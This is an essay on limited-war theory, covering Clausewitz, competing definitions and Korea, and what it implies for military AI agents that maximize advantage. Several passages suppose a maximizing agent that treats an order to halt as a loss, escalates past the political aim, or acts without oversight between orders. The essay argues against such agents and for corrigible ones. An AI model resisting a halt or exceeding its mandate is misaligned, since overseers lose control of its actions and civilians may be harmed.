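# Limited war, political control of force, and AI agents that seek maximal military advantage

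## What limited war means and why it bears on military AI

A limited war is one that a state fights for aims well short of overthrowing the enemy, usually with only part of the force it could use. American writers developed the modern theory of limited war mostly after the Korean War of 1950–1953. The theory rests on the principle that force serves a political purpose. Political leaders decide what they want from a war, and the fighting should go only as far as that purpose requires. Military AI could include AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. An agent built to maximize military advantage would always seek more of it, whatever its government wanted from the war. The theory's founders never had to answer whether a state that believes force must serve bounded political ends would refuse such an agent.

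Limited wars are far older than the theory. *Limited War*, an encyclopedia article from the later 1960s, classes the great majority of international wars as limited and identifies the middle of the eighteenth century as the first notable period of limited warfare between modern states. About five major powers fought short battles of maneuver over dynastic claims and pieces of territory, and civilian life went on much as before. These wars stayed limited partly because the monarchies lacked the means to destroy one another. But military technology was not very different in the more violent periods before and after, so the article also credits rulers' modest aims, a balance of power that discouraged them from pushing an advantage too far, and a wish to avoid the chaos of the earlier religious wars.

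Once nuclear weapons allowed one great power to destroy another outright, weakness no longer kept wars small, and strategists came to believe that governments had to limit them deliberately. Capable military AI may have a similar, smaller effect. Tired staffs, slow orders and missed opportunities have probably kept many campaigns below what their forces could have done. If an AI agent had fewer of these weaknesses, whoever writes its goal would have to set more of the limits.

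### Two ways to define a limited war

Writers define limited war by the belligerents' aims or by the means they use. The political scientist Robert Osgood, whose 1957 book made him the best-known theorist of the subject, defined limited war mainly by the objective for which states fight. He was not entirely consistent, because he added that the belligerents also make less than their utmost effort. The British naval theorist Julian Corbett had earlier made a clearer distinction, building on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Corbett called a war unlimited if it sought to overthrow the enemy government and limited if it sought anything less.

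A definition that appears to come from the American diplomat Robert McClintock instead emphasizes limited means. It describes a conflict short of general war in which a state pursues specific political objectives "using limited forces and limited force". A specific objective can still be large, such as removing a government, so the definition limits war almost entirely by the force used. The encyclopedia article records a still narrower usage, in which a limited war is a local war without nuclear weapons. The article's own broad definition limits both ends and means. The ends fall far short of one state's complete subordination to another, the means fall far short of the belligerents' total resources, and the war ends in a bargain.

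For many wars the choice of definition makes no difference, but it changes the answer when a war is fought with limited means for an unlimited aim. The United States set out in 2014 to "degrade and destroy" Islamic State, the armed group that then held much of Iraq and Syria, and by late 2015 it had about 3,500 military personnel in Iraq. Early commentary called this a limited war because the commitment was small, although the stated aim was the enemy's destruction. Civil wars often show the same mismatch, with lightly armed rebels who seek control of the whole government. Mao Zedong's strategy of revolutionary war also combined a cautious and flexible use of force with a total aim.

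*Are We at War?*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on American thinking about war, argues that limited war can be firmly defined only by its aim. Nobody has said how much effort makes a war limited, it says, so the label has spread to almost everything. Seymour Deitchman's *Limited War and American Defense Policy* (1964) counted thirty-two wars as limited, among them the Chinese Civil War and the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. The criticism is fair, but a definition by aim alone leaves out much of what the theory was for. During the Cold War, the restraint that mattered most was on means, above all the nuclear weapons that the great powers held back.

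The difference between limiting means and limiting aims becomes practical with an AI agent. A limit on means is a list of things the agent may not do, such as use a certain weapon or strike beyond a certain river. The agent may otherwise press as hard as it can for as long as it can. A limit on aims defines the point at which the agent has finished. Without one, a government could find itself in an endless campaign fought by permitted methods. If it limited only the aim, the agent could use appalling methods to achieve a modest goal. The government would therefore need to set both limits, though the aim is harder to write down.

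### Political object and military objective

A war has aims at two levels. The political object is what a state wants from the war, and the military objective is what it tells its armed forces to achieve to get it. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the American political object was to restore the border between them. The military objective, in the words of General Douglas MacArthur's orders, was to "throw the North Koreans out of South Korea".

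Meeting the military objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving the political object. A negotiated withdrawal would have restored the border with no further fighting. And an army can drive out an invader who later regroups and returns, so the state still lacks what it wanted. For this reason, the theory calls for political subordination, the principle that political leaders set the military objectives and may change them throughout a war.

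An AI agent on a battlefield would receive a military objective, or a number that stands for one. The political object would stay with officials, who may revise it overnight after a call from an ally. Military advantage is even further from the political object than an ordinary military objective is. An army can finish driving an enemy across a border, but it can always gain more advantage by destroying another radar site, widening its lead in drones, or wearing down a rival's reserves before they reach the front.

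### Maximizing and bounded agents

Four terms from AI research describe the alternatives.

A *maximizing agent* always prefers more of some quantity, here military advantage. A *bounded agent* stops short of the most it could do because it has a goal it can complete or a limited set of permitted actions. These two kinds of bound match the two definitions of limited war fairly closely, since one definition limits aims and the other limits means.

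*Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing planner that needs a nine-in-ten chance of holding a bridge can take the first plan that offers it, but that plan may not be moderate. *Corrigibility* is an agent's readiness to let its overseers correct, redirect or stop it. It is the nearest equivalent in a machine to political subordination. A government can safely rely on ministers' power to halt a maximizing agent only if the agent accepts the halt, and an agent that values only advantage would treat a halt as a loss.

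The nonprofit METR measures the length of task that AI models can handle, which gives some indication of how much such an agent could do alone. Its newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays an account of the results by the technology publication The Information. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, such figures measure a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need, and do not mean that an agent works unattended for that long.

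Agents score much lower on everyday work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applied a stricter standard to the companies' data by estimating the longest tasks that agents can complete four times in five. He put the limit at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, sixteen for OpenAI.

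None of these figures comes from military work, and another finding suggests that they would carry over to it unevenly. Models do best where software can check the answer and worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The central decisions of a limited war call for judgment. Targets destroyed and ground taken are easy to count, but software can't check whether an enemy is ready to settle or whether one more offensive would bring in a third country. Present agents would probably be better at gaining countable advantage than at telling when their government had gained enough.

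### Three claims to keep apart

The question of refusal contains three separate claims:

1. The limited war tradition gives a state a reason to refuse maximizing military agents.
2. States act on that reason.
3. States would still act on it under existential stakes, that is, when their leaders believe that defeat would end their state or society.

The limited-war theorists who wrote after Korea wanted political considerations to control the whole conduct of war, so that it would serve policy and not become what *Limited War* calls "an instrument of maximum destruction". An AI agent that seeks maximal military advantage fits badly with that aim. The doctrine does not oppose military strength, though. When President Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted it in 1961, they pressed for stronger conventional forces, because a state that can only threaten nuclear war has few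 limited options. Someone who accepts the doctrine could therefore welcome a very capable agent and object only to its goal.

The tradition is also divided over winning. John Garnett, one of the founders of modern strategic studies, called winning "an inappropriate and dangerous goal" in a limited war, and thought that a state close to winning should immediately start holding back. *Are We at War?* argues that this advice leads to endless wars, because a government that is not trying to win is usually not trying seriously to end the war either. It says a government should use decisive force to achieve its chosen political object. Garnett's view calls for an AI agent that eases off as the enemy weakens, while the view in *Are We at War?* would allow one that presses hard until it achieves the object and then stops. The two views disagree about design, but neither supports an agent that continues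 past the object because more advantage is available.

Evidence that the theory of limited war restrains states has to come from their doctrine, their purchases and their conduct in war. A government can accept the theory and still buy an agent that seeks maximal military advantage because a rival is buying one. It can also turn one down because of the price or because its generals are reluctant to give up command, and that refusal would be weak evidence that the theory restrains states.

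Governments also often fail to say what they want from a war. When Congress declared war on Germany and Japan in 1941, it instructed President Roosevelt to bring the conflict to a successful end. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has pointed out that the authorization of force Congress passed after the September 11 attacks contained no such instruction. President Obama relied on the same authorization when he went to war in Iraq in 2014. If legislators leave the end point out of an order to human forces, it is hard to be confident that officials will write one into software.

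The principle that force should serve a political object is weakest as a limit on war when a state's survival is at stake. Limited war theory was developed by people thinking about wars their country could settle without risking its survival. The Korean War was limited for the United States and China but close to total for the two Korean governments, each of which stood to lose everything. A state in that position may accept the principle and still conclude that its object, survival, justifies every advantage it can get. But American strategists took up limited war because they thought an unlimited one would destroy their own country along with the enemy's, so a threat to a state's survival can also be a reason to keep limits.

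## How a political purpose limits the use of force

The best-known argument that a political purpose limits force is in the opening chapter of Book I of Clausewitz's *On War*. Clausewitz had served in the Prussian army against Napoleon, and when he died in 1831 he left the book unfinished, with a note saying that he regarded only this chapter as complete. In it he first imagines a war without politics and argues that nothing within such a war would limit the use of force. He then asks why real wars nearly always stop short of unlimited force.

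### Three interactions that drive war to extremes

Clausewitz defines war as an act of violence meant to compel an opponent to do one's will. He pictures two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other so that he can't resist any further. A state must first disarm its enemy to be sure the enemy will submit, so in the war Clausewitz imagines, disarmament replaces whatever the state originally wanted. Three interactions between the opponents then escalate the war.

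Clausewitz argued that a side that uses force unsparingly, whatever the bloodshed, gains an advantage over an opponent who holds back. The opponent must follow or lose, so the harsher side "dictates the law" and both escalate until only the other's resistance limits them. He thought that mistakes made out of kindness were the worst kind in war, and that it would be absurd to include a principle of moderation in the theory of war. Where civilized states fought less cruelly, he attributed this to their social conditions and their relations with one another. However, unsparing force gives an advantage only over an opponent who uses less, and the advantage disappears once the opponent follows.

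The opponents also drive each other toward larger aims. To make an enemy give in, a state must put him in a position that is worse than the sacrifice it demands and looks likely to last, because an enemy who expects things to improve will hold out. The worst position is complete disarmament, so each side must either disarm the other or credibly threaten to. Each side also fears that an enemy it hasn't yet defeated may still defeat it, so a state that wanted only a province can't safely stop after taking it.

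The last interaction concerns effort. Each side has to match the enemy's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treats as the product of the means available and the strength of the will. A staff can roughly count the means, but it can only guess at the will from the strength of the enemy's motives. Each side tries to exceed its estimate of the other, so both estimates rise. Because resistance is a product, it ends when either factor falls to zero, so an enemy that loses the will to fight may stop even if its army is intact.

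Competition in the use of force is probably the best argument for a military agent that maximizes advantage. If one state fields an agent that takes every available advantage, a rival whose agent is restrained will come under pressure to remove the restraint. Clausewitz did not think that real people went to this extreme. He called it a "logical chimera" to which the human mind would hardly submit, because logical subtleties do not move the human will. However, a machine built to maximize military advantage could well follow that logic.

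### Why real wars stop short

According to Clausewitz, a real war would reach the extreme under three conditions:

1. The war is a completely isolated act, which breaks out suddenly and has no connection with the two states' earlier history.
2. A single decisive blow, or several simultaneous ones, settles it.
3. The result is complete and final, so that nobody has to reckon with the political situation that will follow.

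Real wars don't normally meet these conditions. The opponents already know each other, and each can judge what the other will do tomorrow from what it is doing today, so neither has to plan only against the worst that a perfect enemy could do. Both sides also fall short of perfection.

Clausewitz argues that if a single blow decided a war, every state would prepare to the utmost, because it could not repair any omission later. But a country cannot use all its strength at once. It can mobilize every army, but not every fortress, river, mountain and inhabitant, and its allies often join only after the war has begun. The fighting therefore comes in successive acts, and each act helps both sides judge how much effort the next will need. People also dislike extreme effort, and the hope of doing better later gives them a reason to hold something back. When one side holds back out of weakness, the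 other has a real reason to limit its own effort, so the reciprocity that causes escalation in Clausewitz's theoretical war can also reduce the effort made in a real one.

Clausewitz observes that a defeated state often sees its defeat as a passing evil that later politics may repair. Bassford (2022), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, doubts that the Carthaginians, whose city Rome destroyed, or many others would have agreed.

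All of this restraint depends on circumstances that technology can change. In *Ain't No Party Like a Clausewitz Party*, published by War on the Rocks, Christopher Mewett points out that long-range weapons let a superpower strike anywhere without mobilizing first. A short, devastating blow can then seem to make a long struggle unnecessary, although he questions whether a single unanswered missile strike is a war at all. AI could weaken the restraint further if it made attacks more sudden and more decisive.

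### How the political object sets the aim and the effort

As the pressure toward the extreme weakens, the political object again influences how much force a state uses. The less a state demands, the less resistance it can expect, and the less effort it needs to make. A state also values a small object less, so it will abandon it more readily. For Clausewitz, then, the political object determines both the military objective and the amount of effort.

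*Political Control Over the Use of Force* (Nielsen, 2001) quotes a passage from Clausewitz's next chapter that turns this into a rule for when to stop fighting. The value of the object determines how much a state should sacrifice for it, and for how long. Once the effort exceeds that value, the state must give up the object and make peace, even if its armies are still gaining ground.

The same principle can also require more force. Clausewitz says that it accounts for wars of every degree, from a war of extermination down to an army that merely watches the frontier. "Extermination" is a misleading translation because the German word, as Bassford explains, refers to leaving the enemy's forces unable to carry on the fight, not to mass killing.

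Nielsen shows that Clausewitz applied the principle to support both restraint and great effort. He praised Frederick the Great, the ruler of a small state, for his restraint in the campaign of 1760, and he praised Napoleon for boldly pursuing great objects. The Prussians and Austrians met disaster when they used limited methods against Napoleon in 1805, 1806 and 1809. Nielsen concludes that, for Clausewitz, the best strategy achieves the political object with the least sacrifice, using neither too much effort nor too little. He did not object to great effort in itself, and he expected few limits where a people's survival was at stake.

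Clausewitz also thought that as the motives for war grow stronger, the military and political ends come to coincide. Nielsen doubts that this is always true, and her counterexample comes from Clausewitz's own political writing. In 1818 he defended Prussia's regional militia, which reduced the danger of invasion but increased the danger of revolution. Conservatives wanted to abolish it because they feared for the social order. Prussians who faced the same foreign threat disagreed about what they were trying to preserve, so even a war for survival would have left political choices open.

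Clausewitz says that the political object can't serve as a measure by itself, because it works only through its effect on the people it moves. The same object may affect two peoples quite differently, or one people differently at different times. Between two states that already hate each other, a minor quarrel can cause what he calls "a perfect explosion".

A political purpose may not translate directly into a military objective. An army can conquer a province that the state wants, but if the state wants a trade concession, the army needs a substitute objective that will count for as much when peace is made. Clausewitz warns that the substitute must sometimes be much greater than the political object itself.

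An official who gives an AI agent the goal "restore the border" hasn't told it how much force the border is worth. That depends on how strongly the populations on both sides feel about it, and their feelings may change within a week. A limit on force that was proportionate when the war began could therefore be far too high or too low by the time the agent acts on it.

### A limited aim belongs to one side

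The term "limited war" came after Clausewitz, who never used it, according to Bassford. It appears once in Michael Howard and Peter Paret's standard English translation, where the German text has "limited goal".

Clausewitz used the term "absolute war" for a time. Bassford counts nineteen references to it in *On War*. All but two are in Book VIII, where the term disappears about halfway through, and Book I, which contains Clausewitz's latest writing, doesn't use it. Bassford infers that Clausewitz dropped the idea because it shifted between a description of Napoleon's campaigns and an ideal that nobody could reach. It also made restrained wars look like feeble attempts at absolute war, when competent rulers often had good reasons for restraint. On this reading, the limitless war of Book I is a pure abstraction that Clausewitz sets up in order to reject it as a guide to practice.

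Hew Strachan, Jon Sumida and Jan Willem Honig disagree, and take the imagined war of Book I to be absolute war. Scholars may never settle the dispute, because nobody knows exactly when Clausewitz wrote each part of the manuscript. But Bassford's most useful point doesn't depend on who is right.

Each side in a war has its own aims, and the two sides' aims seldom match. In 1812 Napoleon had a limited political goal: he wanted Russia to comply with his economic isolation of Britain. Tsar Alexander I believed that yielding would end Russia's standing as a great power, and he refused to compromise. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy saw its independence as a limited, defensive goal, while the Union saw an attack on the survival of popular government. A state can therefore give its AI agent a limited aim and still face an enemy that believes its survival is at stake.

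Bassford also separates political aims from military ones. Militarily, a state can try to disarm its enemy or wear down the enemy's will, and either course can serve a small or a large political aim. The United States had limited political aims in its war with Mexico in 1846–1848, yet it made Mexico's forces completely ineffective because the sacrifice this required was acceptable. In 1989 it also disarmed Panama, with few casualties, but its political aim there was to replace the entire government.

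Bassford reads Clausewitz as preferring to disarm the enemy whenever the political object justified the sacrifices. This weakens one argument against an aggressive military agent, since a limited political object does not rule out complete military victory. It gives much less support to an agent that maximizes military advantage, because disarmament can be completed and Bassford finds no passage in which Clausewitz calls for more than making the opposing force ineffective.

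### Who decides while the fighting goes on

Clausewitz writes that real war comes in pulses of violence and lasts long enough for "a guiding intelligence" to change its course. He thought it radically false to picture war as pure violence, which would displace policy the moment war began. Such a war would be like a mine, which can explode only in the direction set beforehand.

Pauses in fighting make political control easier, and Clausewitz offers two explanations for them. Defense is stronger than attack, so a commander may prefer to wait for a defensive battle even when his prospects are getting worse. Each commander also knows his own position much better than his enemy's, and tends to overestimate the enemy. The resulting delays reduce the sense of danger and give a side that has fallen behind time to recover. An AI agent that paused less often would leave ministers fewer chances to reconsider.

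Clausewitz addresses authority more directly in Book VIII. In the old English translation on Bibliomania, an online library, he says it is contrary to common sense to subordinate the political point of view to the military one, because policy created the war. He can imagine politics ending when war begins only if the war is a life-and-death struggle fought from pure hatred. Later in the chapter, he describes the conduct of war, in its main lines, as policy that "takes up the sword in place of the pen". In another passage he says war has its own grammar but not its own logic, meaning that commanders know how fighting works but its purpose comes from outside war.

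Nielsen finds that Clausewitz drew no clear line where the commander's own domain begins. Political considerations influence the planning of a war, of a campaign, and often even of a single battle, but they do not decide where an army posts its guards or sends its patrols. If a statesman knew little about military affairs, Clausewitz wanted him advised rather than excluded. He also wanted the commander-in-chief to sit in the cabinet, and he approved of the allied governments' decision to move their cabinets closer to the fighting in 1813–1815.

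The strategist Michael Handel reads Clausewitz differently, as warning politicians against interfering in the lower-level details of a war. The remark about guards and patrols gives Handel some support, but Nielsen's reading takes better account of what Clausewitz says about battles. Nielsen's reading also makes it hard to justify leaving every decision labeled tactical to an AI agent, because one drone strike on the wrong side of a border could damage a negotiation more than a lost battle would.

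Nielsen stresses that Clausewitz defends political control as the key to success in war, without appealing to moral or constitutional values. If commanders or machines reliably produced better political results when politicians left them alone, his argument would therefore favor leaving them alone. But Clausewitz measures success by the peace a government wants and what it sacrifices to get it, so an agent's record of winning battles would not be enough to justify removing political control.

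Clausewitz assumes that political leaders understand the military means they are using, and he never says what a commander should do with an order that would defeat its own purpose. Nielsen draws on democratic theory to answer this question. The commander should do everything possible to help shape a sensible policy and then accept the statesman's decision, because, as the political scientist Peter Feaver puts it, "civilians have a right to be wrong". If a corrigible AI agent thought an order to halt was a mistake, it would likewise have to warn its overseers and then halt.

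### The case for giving commanders a free hand

Many soldiers have wanted politicians to step back once fighting begins. In Nielsen's reading, Sun Tzu left the decision to go to war to the ruler and the conduct of the war to the general. After President Truman dismissed him, MacArthur told Congress that in war there was "no alternative but to apply every available means" to end it quickly.

Helmuth von Moltke, who planned Prussia's victories over Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, accepted that political leaders might raise or lower their demands as circumstances changed. He argued that a general, who couldn't know what they would finally ask for, should try to gain every possible advantage. Strategy would then serve political ends, but generals would choose the means independently.

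Moltke sometimes argued about policy as well as military means. During the dispute with France over Luxembourg in 1867, he urged immediate war. Howard recounts in *War Plans* that Moltke thought war was inevitable within five years and that German superiority would shrink every day until then. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, settled the dispute peacefully. Moltke could not deny that the settlement was sensible or that politics came first, but he complained that Bismarck would "cost us many lives in his time".

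Bismarck and Moltke clashed again during the war with France. *The Struggle for Civilian or Military Control of the War against France* (German History in Documents and Images) notes that earlier victories had encouraged the General Staff to seek autonomy in political as well as military decisions. In December 1870 Bismarck appealed to King Wilhelm I to keep control in civilian hands. According to the same source, he cared less than Moltke did about starving the people of Paris or staging a victory parade.

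Later German officers took the idea further. *War Without Policy*, a study of the German army from 1866 to 1914, argues that the army accepted war as a political act only in a vague, philosophical sense. The army rejected civilian direction as interference and presented itself as an apolitical body of experts. General Erich Ludendorff, who effectively took over Germany's war effort with Paul von Hindenburg in 1916, wanted politics to serve the war. According to Bassford, he declared that all of Clausewitz's theories had "to be thrown overboard". It seems to have been hard to give officers freedom over the means of war without also giving them influence over its ends.

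But civilians sometimes want to go further in war than soldiers do. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that American civilians set the goal of total victory in the Second World War, and that a properly professional military view would have been more conservative. Nielsen concludes that only research into particular cases can show what soldiers and civilians each want.

Moltke's reasoning could apply to a maximizing agent with hardly any change. Ministers would switch the agent on, let it gather as much military advantage as it could, and switch it off when they had enough to bargain with. They would formally remain in charge because they would make the first and last decisions. The agent would not need to understand what they wanted, and its ignorance might even seem desirable, because ministers change their minds and military advantage is useful for almost any purpose.

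How a government gains military advantage changes what it can achieve with that advantage, so the plan is wrong to assume that a government can build up advantage now and use it later for any purpose. Suppose that a state wants a province back and runs an agent that seeks maximal military advantage for ten days. On the sixth day, the agent destroys the enemy's early-warning radars because this widens its lead. The enemy concludes that an attack on its capital is coming, calls in an ally and refuses to discuss the province. Switching the agent off on the tenth day does not restore the radars. Clausewitz wanted political leaders to influence the direction of a war continuously, but a switch lets them choose only whether it goes on.

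Clausewitz recognized that continuous control causes delays. He called the time lost sending messages to an absent monarch a very serious handicap that even giving the commander the widest powers could not fully remove. He hoped to reduce the delay by bringing the government closer to the army, but even a nearby cabinet could not keep up with software that acts in seconds. Nielsen suggests that political control of small decisions may matter less when commanders have already absorbed the political purpose. Moltke had absorbed some of it, since he grumbled about Luxembourg but accepted the settlement. Between orders, a maximizing agent would have only its measure of advantage to guide it.

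## Korea and the theory of keeping a war limited

The United States changed its aim in the Korean War twice in less than a year. It entered the war in June 1950 to restore the border between North and South, decided that autumn to unify the country by force, and by the following spring was willing to accept a line close to the old one. The strategists who then developed the theory of limited war mostly wanted to know how the fighting had stayed inside Korea and whether a government could contain a war that way again.

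### Restoring the border

On June 25, 1950, North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, which had divided Korea since 1945. The United Nations Security Council called on them to withdraw behind it, and two days later asked member states to help South Korea repel the attack and restore peace in the area. In August, *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (Allison and Emmerson, 1950) still described the military objective in those terms.

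A larger aim had appeared while the Americans were still losing. Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, recounts that in mid-July General MacArthur told two of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that he intended "to destroy and not to drive back" the North Korean army. He thought he might have to occupy all of the North. President Truman was already asking his advisers whether MacArthur should eventually cross the parallel, and they disagreed. His closest advisers expected the front to settle along the parallel, where the UN could offer surrender terms. The Joint Chiefs called that unrealistic and wanted to break the North Korean army first, then let South Korean troops deal with the remnants on both sides of the line.

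The National Security Council's draft policy tried to accommodate both views. Lay (1950), in *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, presented unification as worth pursuing only if it carried no substantial risk of general war with the Soviet Union or China. The drafters thought ground operations in the North would avoid that risk only if Moscow had decided to stay out, which they considered unlikely. They still proposed letting MacArthur cross the parallel, under certain conditions, to destroy the enemy's army. Truman approved the final policy on September 11. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "masterpiece of obfuscation", as the US Army planner Jay Pasquarette recounts in Military Strategy Magazine (2025).

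By mid-September the Americans had suffered nearly 20,000 battle casualties, including more than 4,000 killed, and they and the South Koreans held only the southeastern corner of the country.

### Unifying the country after Inchon

On September 15 MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, the port of Seoul, about 180 miles behind the main North Korean army. He had called the plan a "desperate gamble". Within two weeks his forces had taken most of Seoul and met the troops advancing from the southeast, and the North Koreans were fleeing.

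Pasquarette argues that this success determined the aim of the war. Most American officials had probably doubted that the landing would work, so they had given little thought to what should follow. They had also left the political goal vague, partly because they disagreed and partly because they feared provoking Moscow and Beijing. "There's no stopping MacArthur now," said Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. The speed of the advance added to the pressure to keep going. On September 27 the Army's operations chief, General Charles Bolte, warned that a pause at the parallel would let the North Korean army retreat in good order.

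That day, with Truman's approval, the Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur his first written order to destroy the North Korean armed forces, north of the parallel if necessary. He could go north only if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea and neither country had announced that it would enter or threatened to resist. The Joint Chiefs forbade him to cross the Chinese or Soviet border or to attack either country from the air or sea. As a matter of policy, he was to use only Korean ground troops along the Chinese frontier and in the provinces next to the Soviet Union. Within days George Marshall, the new defense secretary, told him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" as he advanced. On October 7 the UN General Assembly tacitly endorsed the crossing.

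These safeguards soon weakened. On October 3 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would resist if American troops, not just South Koreans, crossed the parallel. Under the order, such a threat was arguably a reason to stop, but officials in Washington distrusted the ambassador and suspected a bluff. On October 9 the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if he met Chinese forces in Korea, he could fight on as long as he saw a reasonable chance of success.

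When Truman met MacArthur at Wake Island on October 15, MacArthur said that the war was over and was "positive" that China would stay out, according to Truman's handwritten note (Truman Library, 1951). The conversation had moved on to reconstruction, and one participant called the North "a challenging opportunity" (meeting record, Truman Library). Later that month, MacArthur lifted the restriction on non-Korean troops near the frontier. The Joint Chiefs "objected in the form of an inquiry", according to Korean War Online.

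Chinese troops already in Korea attacked, and the UN Command's battle casualties rose from about 40 a day in October to 326 a day in the first week of November. Then the Chinese withdrew into the mountains. MacArthur resumed his advance on November 24, and a far larger Chinese offensive began the next day. He reported that "we face an entirely new war", according to Korean War Online, and asked for 74,000 replacements, of whom the Army expected to ship about 23,000 in December. The 1st Marine Division alone had more than 4,000 battle casualties around the Changjin Reservoir. Seoul fell again on January 4, 1951.

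Historians disagree about whether a halt at the parallel would have kept China out. Allen Whiting argued in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) that Beijing intervened reluctantly, out of fear for its security. Chen Jian, who used Chinese sources for *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), found that Mao had begun preparing much earlier and wanted more than a safe border. If Chen is right, a halt might only have postponed the fight. Even then, the advance was a serious mistake, because it left MacArthur's forces divided by a mountain range when the Chinese attacked.

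### Settling near the old line

Truman's government gave up forced unification in stages over the winter and spring. General Matthew Ridgway, who took command of the Eighth Army in late December, made a smaller aim achievable by stopping the Chinese advance. He had little interest in ground for its own sake. In early February he told MacArthur that he would leave Seoul to the Chinese unless he saw a sudden chance to destroy a major enemy force there, according to Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back*. He also thought he would lose too many men holding the 38th parallel. Later that month, according to Korean War Online, Acheson asked Marshall to consider revising the September order so that it would limit a second advance into the North.

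In May 1951 Truman approved a policy of pursuing Korean unification by political means. By July the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written this more limited aim into the orders of Ridgway, who had replaced MacArthur. He was to create conditions for a settlement that would end the fighting, give South Korea a boundary no further south than the 38th parallel, withdraw foreign forces in stages, and let the South build an army strong enough to deter another attack.

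The same orders told Ridgway to inflict "the maximum personnel and matériel losses" on enemy forces in Korea, consistent with the safety of his own. A limited war could therefore include an instruction to maximize something. The orders limited where Ridgway could fight and how much he could risk his troops, and political leaders decided when the losses had served their purpose.

Warrington (1994), in *The American Approach to Limited War*, explains the smaller aim by Clausewitz's rule that the sacrifice should match the value of the object. Americans had little practice applying this rule. Warrington finds that, among their earlier limited wars with foreign enemies, only the War of 1812 required them to reduce their aims after the fighting began. They had hoped to take Canada but settled for the prewar status quo.

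The smaller aim did not bring a quick peace. Armistice talks opened in July 1951, but the war lasted until July 27, 1953, largely because Truman refused to send prisoners home against their will. Close to half of American casualties came after the talks began. About 36,600 Americans died in the war zone, along with well over 100,000 South Korean soldiers and, by China's own count, nearly 200,000 Chinese. Probably two million or more civilians died.

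### MacArthur's demand for a wider war

After the Chinese offensive, MacArthur asked to bomb bases in China, blockade its coast, and use the Chinese Nationalist army, which had retreated to Taiwan after losing the civil war. He did not want to invade the mainland. Time reported that he told senators in May 1951 that his proposals offered the best chance of ending the war quickly and "with the least cost in blood". The two years of stalemate that followed give this argument some weight, as does the fact that an enemy with safe bases across a border can rest a beaten army and send it back.

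MacArthur's wrong predictions weakened his case, however. During the winter he had insisted that his troops could not stay in Korea unless he could bomb China. By February, Ridgway was advancing without any such bombing, and MacArthur claimed only that the troops could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea without it. He had also been wrong about Chinese intervention, and widening the war would have depended on his being right about the Soviet Union.

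MacArthur told Congress that practically every military leader concerned with the campaign had shared his views, including the Joint Chiefs, according to Time's *The Old Soldier*. The Joint Chiefs had considered some of his measures in January as possible responses to an emergency, but they opposed his program at the Senate hearings. Bradley said it would involve the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". They gave several reasons:

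- China's weapons came largely from the Soviet Union, so bombing Chinese cities would not stop the supply.
- A full air campaign could leave the Air Force too weak to deter Moscow.
- A blockade would leak unless it covered Hong Kong and the ports the Soviets used, and it would divide the allies.
- The Nationalist troops would probably make little difference in Korea, and Taiwan needed them for its own defense.

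The Joint Chiefs treated the existing limits as conditional. In January 1951 they agreed with the State Department that American aircraft should bomb bases in Manchuria, the region of China across the Yalu River from Korea, if large air attacks on UN troops came from there. A State Department paper shows that later that year officials listed restrictions to lift if the armistice talks failed, including the ban on attacking power plants on the Korean bank of the Yalu.

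The dispute over aims also became a dispute over who could announce them. Truman Library records show that in August 1950 Truman ordered MacArthur to withdraw a public message about Taiwan that conflicted with American policy. In December Truman told commanders to clear such statements with Washington. On March 20, 1951, the Joint Chiefs informed MacArthur that Truman was preparing an offer to negotiate. Four days later MacArthur issued his own statement, which belittled China's military power and hinted at an attack on its territory. The Joint Chiefs then reminded him of the December order in a message that WW2DB's *US Joint Chiefs of Staff Message to MacArthur to Limit Statements* (1951) reproduces. On April 5 the Republican leader in the House read out a letter in which MacArthur supported using the Nationalist troops and wrote that there was "no substitute for victory".

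Marshall, Acheson, Bradley and the presidential adviser Averell Harriman unanimously recommended dismissing MacArthur. Truman relieved him on April 11, stating that MacArthur could not give "wholehearted support" to the government's policies (Truman Library, *Statement by the President*, 1951). In a broadcast that day, Truman defended "a limited war in Korea" as a way to prevent a third world war (Teaching American History, *Report to the American People on Korea*, 1951).

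Political control of MacArthur was much weaker while he was winning. When he changed his orders about the frontier in October, he received only an inquiry. Truman dismissed him six months later, after the Chinese intervention that MacArthur had confidently ruled out.

### Limits without an agreement

The two sides never signed an agreement on how to fight, but both observed important limits.

| Limit | UN Command | China and the Soviet Union |
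|---|---|---|
| Territory | Confined ground fighting to Korea and, under the July 1951 orders, kept aircraft and surface warships at least 12 miles from Soviet territory in Asia | Confined ground fighting to Korea and did not attack Japan |
| Sanctuaries | Generally left airfields and supply bases in Manchuria alone | Generally left the crowded port of Pusan and UN shipping alone |
| Weapons | Used no nuclear weapons | Used no nuclear weapons and kept most of their air power away from UN ground troops |
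| Open involvement | Said little in public about the Soviet pilots they detected | China called its soldiers volunteers, and Soviet pilots flew with Chinese or North Korean markings and stayed behind the front |

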